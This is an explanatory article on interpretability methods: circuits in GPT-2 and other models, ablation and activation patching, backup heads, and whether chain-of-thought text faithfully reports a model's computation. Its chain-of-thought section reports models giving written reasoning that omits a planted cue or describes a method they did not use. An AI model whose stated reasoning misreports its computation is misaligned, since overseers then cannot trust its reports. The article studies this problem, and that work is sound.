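# Necessity, Sufficiency and Completeness as Tests of Circuits and Written Reasoning

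## Circuits, written reasoning and the three criteria

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. Researchers offer two kinds of explanation for what a model does. One is a circuit, a small set of parts inside the network that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. The other is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which readers take as an account of how the model reached its answer.

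Researchers who study circuits and those who study written reasoning test their explanations in much the same way. They remove or alter the components or reasoning steps in an explanation, run the model again and compare the answers. Both groups call explanations necessary, sufficient, complete and faithful, but they do not always use these words in the same sense.

### What a circuit claims

Most language models follow a design known as the transformer, which Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe step by step. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Within a layer, attention heads bring information from earlier tokens into a token's vector, and a feed-forward sublayer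 then transforms each vector on its own. Both add their results to what was already there:

h(layer l) = h(layer l − 1) + a + f

Here h is the token's vector, a is the contribution of the attention heads, and f is the contribution of the feed-forward sublayer. The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

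A component is any part of the network that a researcher can alter separately, such as an attention head, a neuron or a connection between two parts. Its activation is the set of numbers it outputs on a particular input. Training fixes the network's weights, but the activations differ from prompt to prompt. A researcher can overwrite one activation during a run, let the later layers compute with the new value, and see whether the answer changes.

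A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that somebody claims produces a particular behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example, found in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". The proposed circuit contains 26 heads. Some detect that one name occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a group of "name mover" heads copies the remaining name to the output. The claim also implies that the other 118 heads contribute little to this task.

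Such a claim can be wrong even when every head in the circuit does what its discoverers say. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, the gap between the scores for the right and the wrong name shrank by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. This is called redundancy, where two or more parts can each produce the behaviour, so removing one changes little. Similarly, disabling any single feed-forward sublayer except the first did the task little harm, but disabling all those after the first left the model unable to do it. Yet the circuit consists only of attention heads, and the experiments that test it leave the feed-forward sublayers running.

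### What written reasoning claims

A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes between the prompt and its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, applies Pythagoras's theorem to get 13 cm, adds the three lengths and answers 30 cm. Anyone who knows some geometry can follow this explanation, and nobody has to search the network to find it.

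However, the same network produces the text and the answer, and nothing guarantees that the text describes the computation behind the answer. Suppose the prompt had also contained the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". As Barez and colleagues point out, a model might copy that total into its last step and answer 32 cm without mentioning where the figure came from. Researchers check for such omissions with a hint test, in which they add a cue to the prompt that changes the answer, then see whether the written reasoning mentions it.

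Barez and colleagues recount work by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, computed 36 + 59. They found features that worked like a lookup table ("something near 36 plus something near 60") alongside features that calculated the sum. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. This explanation came after the fact, and a model might do better when it reasons before answering. But the case shows that a model can fluently describe a standard method when its actual computation was rather different. Barez and colleagues suggest that such mismatches arise because a transformer computes along many routes at once, while a text can follow only one at a time.

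Much research relies on the assumption that a model's written reasoning accurately describes its computation. The same authors classified 1,000 papers on chain of thought from mid-2024 to mid-2025 and judged that 217 of them based a method or a safety argument on that assumption. The figure is an estimate because a language model did most of the classifying from excerpts.

### Two meanings of "faithful"

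*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a short opinion piece on systems that process language, is the usual starting point for judging either kind of explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg define a faithful interpretation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the interpretation. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive but false account of how the model reached it, may be worse off than one who sees no account. They conclude that human ratings of explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could recognise the true process would not need the explanation.

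Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to treating faithfulness as either present or absent. Any explanation simplifies, so it will depart from what the model does on some inputs, and a critic who looks for a counterexample will find one. They wanted faithfulness judged by degree instead, for a particular model and task or for a particular region of inputs. They did not supply a formal definition of faithfulness, and they said that the field had none. Six years later, *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that reason in writing, adopts their idea of faithfulness and still reports no consensus on how to define it.

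The two fields have since used "faithfulness" to mean different things. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour when run without the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues introduced this version of the criterion for the Mary and John circuit, and it compares only outputs. A chain of thought is faithful if the written reasoning matches the process that produced the answer, which is much closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg meant.

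The circuit criterion would be equivalent to the criterion for written reasoning only if two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much earlier work relied on this assumption, but they did not defend it. Redundancy is a good reason to doubt it. If a model contains two separate mechanisms for one task, either can reproduce the output alone, but neither is a full account of what the model does. Researchers can therefore call a circuit "faithful" on evidence that would not justify calling a chain of thought faithful.

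### Necessity and sufficiency

One notation serves both fields. Let S be the explanation, meaning whatever it names, and let R be the remainder. For a circuit, S is the set of components in it and R is the rest of the network. For a chain of thought, S is the written reasoning and R is the prompt, from which the model might answer directly. Let Y be a score that rises with the behaviour under study, such as the probability of the original answer. Three values of it matter:

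- Y(S, R), with both intact
- Y(∅, R), with S removed
- Y(S, ∅), with only S kept

S is necessary if removing or altering it changes the behaviour while everything else stays in place, so the drop Y(S, R) − Y(∅, R) is large. S is sufficient if the behaviour still appears when S is present and the rest is removed or corrupted, so the shortfall Y(S, R) − Y(S, ∅) is close to zero.

Both differences come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for models that mark the words in a text that support their verdict. It calls the drop "comprehensiveness", which suggests completeness, but the score measures the effect of removing the marked words. Its "sufficiency" score measures the shortfall, so lower is better.

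A lamp with two switches shows why one criterion does not imply the other. Switch A is S, switch B is R, and a switch is "removed" when it is off. The current has to pass through both switches if they are wired in series, but can pass through either one if they are wired in parallel.

| Wiring | A and B on | A removed | Only A kept | Verdict on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series | lit | dark | dark | necessary, not sufficient |
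| Parallel | lit | lit | lit | sufficient, not necessary |

Networks contain both arrangements, which are called AND and OR. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, explain that a circuit is necessary but not sufficient if it performs an indispensable step of a task, and sufficient but not necessary if it duplicates work done elsewhere. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes how researchers overlook this when they show that intervening on some components changes the output and then write of "the" mechanism, although other routes may be just as sufficient.

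*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) argues that the criteria are also independent for written reasoning. A chain of thought may contain enough information to work out the answer even though the model answers directly from the prompt. The text is then sufficient, but editing it would not change the model's answer.

An explanation can meet both criteria, but the two results may concern different behaviours. Chang and Bergen looked for the parameters behind bigram predictions, which guess the next token from the current one alone. In a model with about a billion parameters, they found a subset, 0.17 per cent of those outside the token embeddings, whose predictions correlated at 0.959 with true bigram predictions when every other parameter in the layers was set to zero. Removing the subset from the full model made it repeat one frequent token, while removing a random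 subset of the same size had almost no effect. They call the subset necessary and sufficient for basic next-token prediction, but their more careful wording is that it is sufficient for bigram prediction and necessary for reasonable prediction in general. These are different behaviours with different scores Y. They also note that the whole model passes both tests trivially, which is why a circuit has to be small to be informative.

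With real scores, the two criteria can rank two explanations in opposite orders. In the movie-review task of DeYoung and colleagues, ranking words by the gradient (how sensitive the output is to each word) gave an average drop of 0.142 and a shortfall of 0.112. Ranking them by attention weight gave 0.129 and 0.097. Gradients did slightly better on removal, and attention weights did slightly better on sufficiency. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that such reversals need not result from measurement error, because the definitions permit them.

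### Three senses of completeness

Completeness has three senses, so it needs more care than the other two criteria. Circuit completeness, as Wang and colleagues use the term, means that the circuit includes every component that matters to the behaviour. Reporting completeness, which Barez and colleagues require of a chain of thought, means that the written reasoning mentions every factor that mattered to the answer. Screening off, which Jia and colleagues call completeness, means that once you know the written reasoning, the prompt gives no further information about the answer.

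In the parallel wiring, switch A alone is incomplete in the circuit sense, since B can light the lamp too. The triangle text that ends in 32 cm is incomplete in the reporting sense because it never mentions the planted line. It is less clear whether the text also fails to screen off the prompt, because it does contain the figure 32, and a text can leave out an influence and still screen off the prompt.

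### What takes the place of the missing part

The symbol ∅ leaves open how a component is removed, and that choice can change the result of the test. Suppose an electrician takes switch A out of the series wiring. If she leaves a gap in the wire, the lamp goes dark and A appears necessary, but if she joins the loose ends, the lamp stays lit and A appears dispensable.

A network poses the same problem, because later layers always receive some numbers from earlier ones, and no number means "nothing". Ablation means overwriting a component's output with an uninformative value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero, the obvious choice, is arbitrary, since nothing makes it a neutral state for a component. Alternatives include the component's average over some set of inputs, its value on a different input, and a constant chosen to do the model as little damage as possible.

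An average in turn depends on the inputs used to compute it. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names instead of sentences like the one about Mary and John. Every sentence like that one repeats a name, so a head that signals a repeated name would do so in all of them, and the average would preserve the signal. The head would count as removed, but part of its effect would remain. Similar choices arise with written reasoning, which researchers may cut short, delete in part or seed with errors. Barez and colleagues warn that an edited text may be unlike anything the model would write, so a changed answer could be due to the strangeness of the text and reveal little about the edited step.

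A test's result also depends on the inputs used. With parallel wiring, A is necessary to keep the lamp lit only on evenings when B is off. The analysis of the Mary and John circuit used sentences built from 15 templates. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated Mary's name as well, the model preferred the wrong name in 23 per cent of cases, and some heads behaved in ways the original analysis had not covered. Shanklin and colleagues, writing about explanations that select or score parts of the input, add that an evaluator must decide which response counts in the explanation's favour and how to combine the results. Their argument applies readily to circuits and written reasoning, where "necessary" is shorthand for necessary under a given replacement and on given inputs.

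In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on the original input (the clean run) and on an input changed so that the behaviour disappears or differs (the corrupted run), then overwrites a component's output in one run with its value from the other. Denoising puts clean values into the corrupted run, and noising puts corrupted values into the clean run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) interprets denoising as a test of whether the patched part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it.

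*PatchLens* (2026) illustrates the method with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher copies one activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run and checks whether the answer changes from Rome to Paris. If the behaviour to explain is the answer "Paris", this is denoising, and the change counts as evidence of sufficiency. If it is the answer "Rome", the Colosseum run is the clean one, so the same patch is noising and the change counts as evidence of necessity.

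## Ablation and patching: breaking a behaviour and restoring it

When researchers test a single component, the run they overwrite determines whether the result bears on necessity or sufficiency. The replacement value they use affects how much the result can be trusted.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

To ablate an attention head, a researcher overwrites its output in a run on the original prompt. For the sentence about Mary and John, the usual score is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If ablation lowers this difference, the head contributed to the task.

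Zero ablation replaces the head's output with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a set of prompts. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on one other prompt, often chosen at random, so the effect depends on which prompt is used. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) took replacement values from 15 other prompts and found that the effect varied substantially between them.

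Replacing a head's output with its average may introduce a vector the head never produces on any prompt. Resampling avoids this by using the head's output from another prompt, but that output may carry information about the other prompt into the run.

In all these methods, the researcher tests necessity by overwriting the clean run and looking for a drop in the behaviour. The methods differ only in what is used for ∅ in Y(∅, R).

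### Noising and denoising

Activation patching needs a second prompt that differs from the original in a chosen respect. *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide by Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda, uses "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Suppose the behaviour to explain is the answer "Rome", so that the Colosseum run is the clean one. Noising then has these steps:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
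2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one component with its saved value.
3. Check whether "Rome" loses ground to "Paris".

For denoising, the researcher saves the Colosseum run, overwrites one component in the Louvre run with its saved value, and checks whether "Rome" comes back. In either direction, she repeats this for every component of interest.

| Test | Source of the new value | Run overwritten | Result to look for |
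|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | zeros | clean | behaviour breaks |
| Mean ablation | average over many runs | clean | behaviour breaks |
| Resample ablation | run on another prompt | clean | behaviour breaks |
| Noising | corrupted run | clean | behaviour breaks |
| Denoising | clean run | corrupted | behaviour returns |

Ablation and patching can each test necessity or sufficiency, although a common shorthand links ablation only with necessity and patching only with sufficiency. The direction of a patch determines which of the two it tests. Noising is a form of patching that tests necessity, as ablating a component does, and Heimersheim and Nanda even list "resample ablation" as another name for it. Ablating everything outside a circuit tests whether the circuit is sufficient.

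The two directions measure different quantities. Let S be the patched component and R everything else, and let ∅ now stand for a corrupted value:

- noising effect = Y(S, R) − Y(∅, R)
- denoising effect = Y(S, ∅) − Y(∅, ∅)

Y(∅, ∅) is the score of the corrupted run without patching. In denoising, the rest of the model starts out corrupted, but the layers after S recompute their activations using S's output. S is sufficient if the denoising effect equals the full gap between the corrupted and clean scores.

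Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, study the difference between the two effects:

interaction = Y(S, R) − Y(∅, R) − Y(S, ∅) + Y(∅, ∅)

The interaction measures how much a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. If it is zero, noising and denoising give the same number. If it is large, a component can look vital under one method and irrelevant under the other.

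### AND and OR circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the asymmetry with a circuit of three components, in which A and B feed C, and only C connects to the output. In the AND version, C works if A and B are both clean. In the OR version, one clean input is enough.

Suppose the researcher patches A. Noising corrupts A and leaves B clean, while denoising makes A clean and leaves B corrupted. Either way, C receives one clean input and one corrupted input, so it is off if it is an AND gate and on if it is an OR gate. C is on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run, so noising A changes C only if it is an AND gate, and denoising A changes C only if it is an OR gate.

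| Component patched | Direction | Effect in the AND circuit | Effect in the OR circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | noising | behaviour breaks | none |
| A or B | denoising | none | behaviour returns |
| C | noising | behaviour breaks | behaviour breaks |
| C | denoising | behaviour returns | behaviour returns |

Noising finds all three components of the AND circuit but only C in the OR circuit, while denoising finds all three components of the OR circuit but only C in the AND circuit. (The guide's passage on the OR circuit seems to contradict the table because it has "denoising" in two places where the logic requires "noising".) Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, reach the same result for gates with any number of inputs. They add that most automatic circuit-finding methods rely on noising and so tend to leave out redundant parts.

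If the score is 1 when the behaviour appears and 0 when it does not, the interaction for A is +1 in the AND circuit and −1 in the OR circuit. Real heads fall between these two cases. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. For one name mover, head 9 in layer 9, the denoising effect was 2.575 and the noising effect was 0.294, so the interaction was −2.281. This head ranked first by denoising effect but twelfth by noising effect.

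Other heads showed the opposite pattern. Nine heads help to detect that a name occurs twice, which is useful only if later heads act on that information. All nine ranked in the top 26 under noising, but only one did under denoising, in nineteenth place. A researcher who used only noising or only denoising would systematically miss some heads, and testing more prompts of the same kind would not reveal them.

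The gates are still a simplification. The same study found a positive interaction for the two "negative name movers", heads that push the model towards the wrong name. Their relation to the other heads does not fit the AND pattern. Heads like these complicate necessity tests generally, because noising them improves the score.

### The "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit

It is easy to read too much into a positive denoising result, as another made-up example by Heimersheim and Nanda shows. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" (the vector the model looks up for that word) to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". No other part of the model affects this prediction, and the corrupted prompts consist of random English words.

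Noising shows that both embeddings, the head and the neuron are necessary, because corrupting any of them breaks the completion. In denoising, only restoring the neuron recovers the completion. Restoring the head gives the neuron "Nobel" with a random word, and restoring the embedding of "Peace" gives it "Peace" with a random word, so in both cases one of the two inputs it needs is missing.

Restoring the neuron works even though it is only the last step, because the patch inserts a value from the clean run, where the embeddings and the head had already contributed to it. The neuron is sufficient in the sense that its clean value restores the answer, but it could not have reached that value by itself from random words. Heimersheim and Nanda say that denoising identifies a cross-section of the circuit, a place the relevant information passes through on its way to the output. In the extreme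 case, restoring the entire residual stream after the last layer would always bring the answer back but would reveal nothing about how the model computed it.

To see more of the circuit, researchers can use path patching, which sends the new value to only one chosen component while all others receive the old one. In the example, denoising two paths is enough, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron. With noising, the researcher can corrupt every path except those from "Nobel" to the head, from the head to the neuron, and from "Peace" to the neuron. These three paths make up the whole circuit, and the two denoised paths are again a cross-section of it.

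Changing one word at a time also helps. If the corrupted prompt replaces only "Nobel", denoising the head restores the answer, because "Peace" is already in the prompt. If it replaces only "Peace", the head copies the same word in both runs, so patching it changes nothing in either direction. The same head can therefore be sufficient, irrelevant, or necessary but not sufficient, depending on the corrupted prompt.

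### Why removal misses redundant parts

In the OR circuit, a necessity test misses components that can stand in for each other, and the same happens with the name movers of GPT-2 small. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 11 per cent, from 2.57 to 2.29. Wang and colleagues had reported a loss of 5 per cent. The direct contribution of eight "backup" heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68 when the name movers were removed. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

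To test whether the backup heads had saved the answer, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backup heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that they could not respond to the removal. The logit difference then fell by a further 0.57.

A perfectly dormant backup is hard to find by any test on the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that it can have the same activation, gradient and zero ablation effect as a component that does nothing. They therefore remove the name movers first, measure the effect of ablating each remaining head, and subtract the effect of ablating that head in the intact model. The resulting ranking placed a backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best ranking based on the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the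 figure fell to 40 per cent, which is worse than chance. The backups are thus necessary when those particular name movers are gone.

McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a larger, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they measured each layer's importance in two ways. One was the layer's direct contribution to the logit of the top answer, with every later layer held fixed. The other was the drop in that logit when they ablated the layer and let the later ones respond. They expected the drop to be at least as large as the direct contribution, because an ablation can also remove information that later layers use, but in most layers the drop was smaller.

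Two responses explain the difference. After one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less when it had already fallen. At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit, so an attention layer that contributes 1.0 would appear to contribute about 0.3. Heimersheim and Nanda consider 0.3 of a key component's effect large enough to notice, and it often will be, but the same reduction could put a modest contributor below the threshold for inclusion in a circuit.

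Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so there must be at least one other cause.

### Backups and counterweights

Later measurements raise doubts about whether "backup" is the right word for all these components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that, of the four backup heads that behave most like name movers, three had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Other heads did respond to the removal of the name movers. The noising effect of one rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and another switched from hurting the task (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). These differences between heads are compatible with the threefold rise that Gong and colleagues report, since they counted only direct contributions and summed them over all eight heads.

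Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that some components always oppose a signal, and that an ablation releases this opposition rather than switching anything on. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judge whether a statement is true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They set these neurons to a series of values and measured how the contributions of later components changed.

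They put the values on a scale they call the dose, λ. It is +1 for the neuron's value on the original statement and −1 for its value on a matching statement with the opposite verdict, so 0 is the midpoint between the two. Within this range, the contribution E of a later component follows a nearly straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the core neurons, and γ is the slope. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, meaning it contributes more to the correct verdict as the core signal weakens. Of 81 components that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. One neuron in Google's Gemma-2-9B contributed −2.1 to the correct verdict in the ordinary run and +3.9 at the far end of the series, which lies well beyond the range of natural values.

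If a component switches on in an emergency, its response should stay flat up to some point and then rise. The straight lines are evidence against such a switch, as is Gong and colleagues' finding that the backup heads respond more strongly as more name movers are removed. On the Mary and John task, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test also followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. But their main evidence comes from one kind of question with a one-word answer. Three of the ten heads did not fit, so it seems too early to conclude that self-repair has a single explanation.

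There is other evidence that this kind of opposition exists before any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream in ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 is an exact reversal and 0 means unrelated directions. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. They did not find the pattern in GPT-2, so it cannot explain GPT-2's backup heads.

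On either account, removing one component understates what it contributed, but the accounts differ on what belongs in the circuit. A description of the model's normal behaviour ought to include a counterweight, because it is active in every ordinary run, whereas a dormant backup matters only once something else has failed.

Some circuits have no substitute of either kind. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes circuits for the concept of animacy in four models. After deleting each circuit's connections, the researchers repeated their search on what was left and found no compact replacement that could do the task. A different search method might have found one, but the result suggests that researchers need to check for redundancy in each case.

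### How the replacement value changes the verdict

The dose scale also shows why zero is a poor stand-in for "nothing". For a replacement value v, the dose is

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the opposite statement minus its value on the original. Suppose a neuron outputs 4 on a true statement and 2 on the false version. Then m is 3, Δ is −2, and setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −3. The researcher meant to remove the signal for "true". Instead, she has pushed the neuron three times as far from the midpoint as the false statement would. For another pair of statements, the same zero could be a mild dose. Ahmad and colleagues point out that mean and resample ablation have this problem too, because the data determine the dose and the experimenter does not.

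Li and Janson draw a related distinction between two kinds of damage. An ablation can delete information about the prompt, which is what a necessity test should measure. It can also "spoof" the later layers by giving them false information, or values that clash with everything else they receive and that they never met in training. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, try to isolate the deletion by choosing the constant that does the least harm:

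a* = the constant a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

M(x) is the intact model's output on prompt x, M(x, a) is its output when the component has the value a, and L measures how far apart the two are. In practice, gradient descent improves the constant, starting from the average.

The argument for optimal ablation is that a constant is the same for every prompt, so it holds no information about any particular one. Zero, the average and the optimal constant a* therefore delete the same amount of information, and any extra damage from zero or the average must come from spoofing. The same reasoning applies to a value taken from a randomly drawn prompt. For the median component on the Mary and John task, optimal ablation did 11.1 per cent of the damage of zero ablation, 17.7 per cent of the damage of resample ablation and 33.0 per cent of the damage of mean ablation. By this measure,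 spoofing accounted for almost nine-tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation.

Spoofing makes components look more necessary than they are, and self-repair makes them look less necessary. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

Like mean ablation, optimal ablation uses a constant suited to a given set of prompts, so it can preserve any signal that all of them share, such as the repetition of a name. Since a* gives the lowest estimate of a component's importance of any constant, an effect that remains under a* is strong evidence that the component matters. But a component that appears not to matter may have been doing the same thing on every prompt.

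Denoising has a similar problem, because its results depend on how the corrupted run is made. One early method adds random noise to the embeddings of the key words. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared it with swapping the key words for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, they restored several neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, and the peak was two to five times as high as with swapped words. Earlier work had used such peaks to argue that models recall facts in those layers.

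On the Mary and John task, the noise made a head that normally helps to signal the repeated name look harmful. Zhang and Nanda found that this head's usual attention pattern had largely disappeared. They suspect that noise produces values unlike those that occur in normal use, but they call their evidence tentative. Noise does not always exaggerate effects, since swapping words gave the sharper result on some arithmetic tasks.

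The amount of noise also matters. The guide by Heimersheim and Nanda cites a finding by Zhang and Nanda that the model can still get the answer right with only slightly less noise than the original method used. Denoising then has nothing to restore, so every component will appear to have little effect.

### What a prompt pair can reveal

Patching detects only components whose activations differ between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", which can locate components that distinguish the two politicians. It cannot locate a component that recognises political leaders in general, or one that prepares the model to name a country, because these behave the same way in both runs. Such a component may be indispensable even though patching it has no effect. Zero ablation could reveal it, but would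 also pick up components that handle grammar or the language of the prompt.

This selectivity is useful when the researcher chooses the pair to answer a specific question. She can replace the Colosseum with the Louvre to find where a model represents the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", or use the same phrase in Italian to find where it represents the language. If she swaps the two names throughout the Mary and John sentence, she can trace who receives the drink but not the position of that name, because the recipient is still the first person mentioned. Using three unrelated names instead removes the repetition and exposes a much larger part of the circuit.

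Two such pairs can lead to opposite conclusions about the same head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that head 5 in layer 5 had the second-largest noising effect of all 144 heads when the corrupted sentence contained three different names. When the corrupted sentence swapped the two names instead, the head was no longer in the top 26. A name still repeats after the swap, so this pair is unlikely to reveal a head that helps detect repetition.

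The choice of pair also affects how well noising and denoising agree. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the interaction is at most the product of three quantities: the change in the component between the two prompts, the change in everything that bypasses it, and the curvature of the later layers' response. The first two are small when the prompts are nearly alike. In GPT-2 small, the rankings from noising and denoising correlated at 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the Mary and John task, the correlation was 0.919 with swapped names and 0.509 with three different names. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three different names fell to 0.15.

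Similar prompts therefore give consistent results partly because they test less. Agreement on an artificial model is also only weakly reassuring. Researchers often check their methods on small transformers compiled from written programs, and in 99 of 129 such models the interaction was practically zero throughout.

The corrupted prompt usually supplies the wrong answer used in the score, which can produce false evidence of sufficiency. In the Louvre run, the model strongly predicts "Paris". A patch that only damages the model will lower the logit of "Paris", and the logit difference will move towards "Rome" even if the patch carries no information about the Colosseum. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately, because a component that restores the behaviour should raise the logit of "Rome".

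They also recommend changing as little as possible between prompts when searching for components, so that each effect is easy to interpret. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend varying everything the circuit is supposed to handle and corrupting all the components outside it at once.

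## Whole circuits: running them alone, removing them and finding what is missing

A circuit is a claim about a set of components, so testing them one at a time cannot show whether it is true. Researchers therefore test the whole set, either by running the circuit with everything else knocked out or by knocking out the circuit and running the rest. Wang and colleagues added a harder test, which they called completeness, in which they damage the circuit and the full model in the same way and check that the two still behave alike. Later researchers have often used the same name for a simpler test.

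### The Mary and John circuit

Wang and colleagues found the 26 heads of their circuit by working backwards from the output. They used path patching to look for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on.

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | copy the name they attend to into the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | do the same with the opposite sign, lowering that name's score |
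| Backup name movers | 8 | take over the copying when the name movers are gone |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Duplicate token and induction heads | 7 | detect the repetition |
| Previous token heads | 2 | supply the induction heads with the preceding word |

The heads that detect the repetition mainly carry information about where the repeated name first occurred, and very little about which name it was. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with values from sentences that gave a different position signal. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Values from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8 per cent of that effect.

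The circuit specifies positions as well as heads. An S-inhibition head, for example, acts at the last word of the prompt. The circuit includes 1.1 per cent of the model's combinations of head and position.

### Running the circuit alone

To score a circuit C, Wang and colleagues knock out everything outside it and measure the average logit difference:

F(C) = average over prompts of (logit of the right name − logit of the wrong name)

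F(M) is the same average for the full model M. Over 100,000 sentences it was 3.56, and the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. A circuit is faithful if |F(M) − F(C)| is small. For the 26 heads the gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's performance.

In the notation used here for both fields, F(M) is Y(S, R) and F(C) is Y(S, ∅), so faithfulness tests sufficiency. What the circuit is sufficient for depends on what the knockout leaves in place. The averages over sentences with three unrelated names don't indicate which name to choose, but they keep the sentence's grammar and the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to pick the right name.

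Chang and Bergen have a different worry, that starting from an otherwise empty network cannot show how one circuit builds on another. They propose adding the circuit to a small subnetwork whose behaviour researchers already understand, such as their own subnetwork for bigram predictions. If the subnetwork does f₀ and the circuit supposedly does f₁, the two together should do f₀ + f₁, wherever adding the behaviours makes sense. They leave this test to future work.

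### How the score depends on the test

How much of a figure like 87 per cent is due to the circuit, and how much to the way researchers tested it? Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that a tester has to make:

- the size of the units, such as heads or neurons
- whether to overwrite a unit's whole output or only one connection
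- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices throughout. The last two items on the list alone produce four different tests:

| Starting run | Intervention | What should happen if the circuit is right |
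|---|---|---|
| Clean | corrupt the circuit | the behaviour disappears |
| Clean | corrupt everything else | the behaviour remains |
| Corrupted | restore the circuit | the behaviour returns |
| Corrupted | restore everything else | the behaviour stays absent |

Corrupting everything outside the circuit is a stricter test of sufficiency than restoring the circuit in a corrupted run, because it lets the clean prompt affect the answer only through the circuit. When a researcher restores the circuit instead, the clean signal can also travel through connections outside the circuit.

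Miller and colleagues then retested the Mary and John circuit, changing the method a little at a time. Scores fell when they used values from individual sentences instead of averages, although the difference was statistically significant only when they overwrote whole outputs. Scores also fell when they ignored the circuit's token positions, but rose substantially when they overwrote single connections instead of whole outputs. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so a test that overwrites connections and takes token positions into account fits their claim best. The median score on that test was well over 100 per cent.

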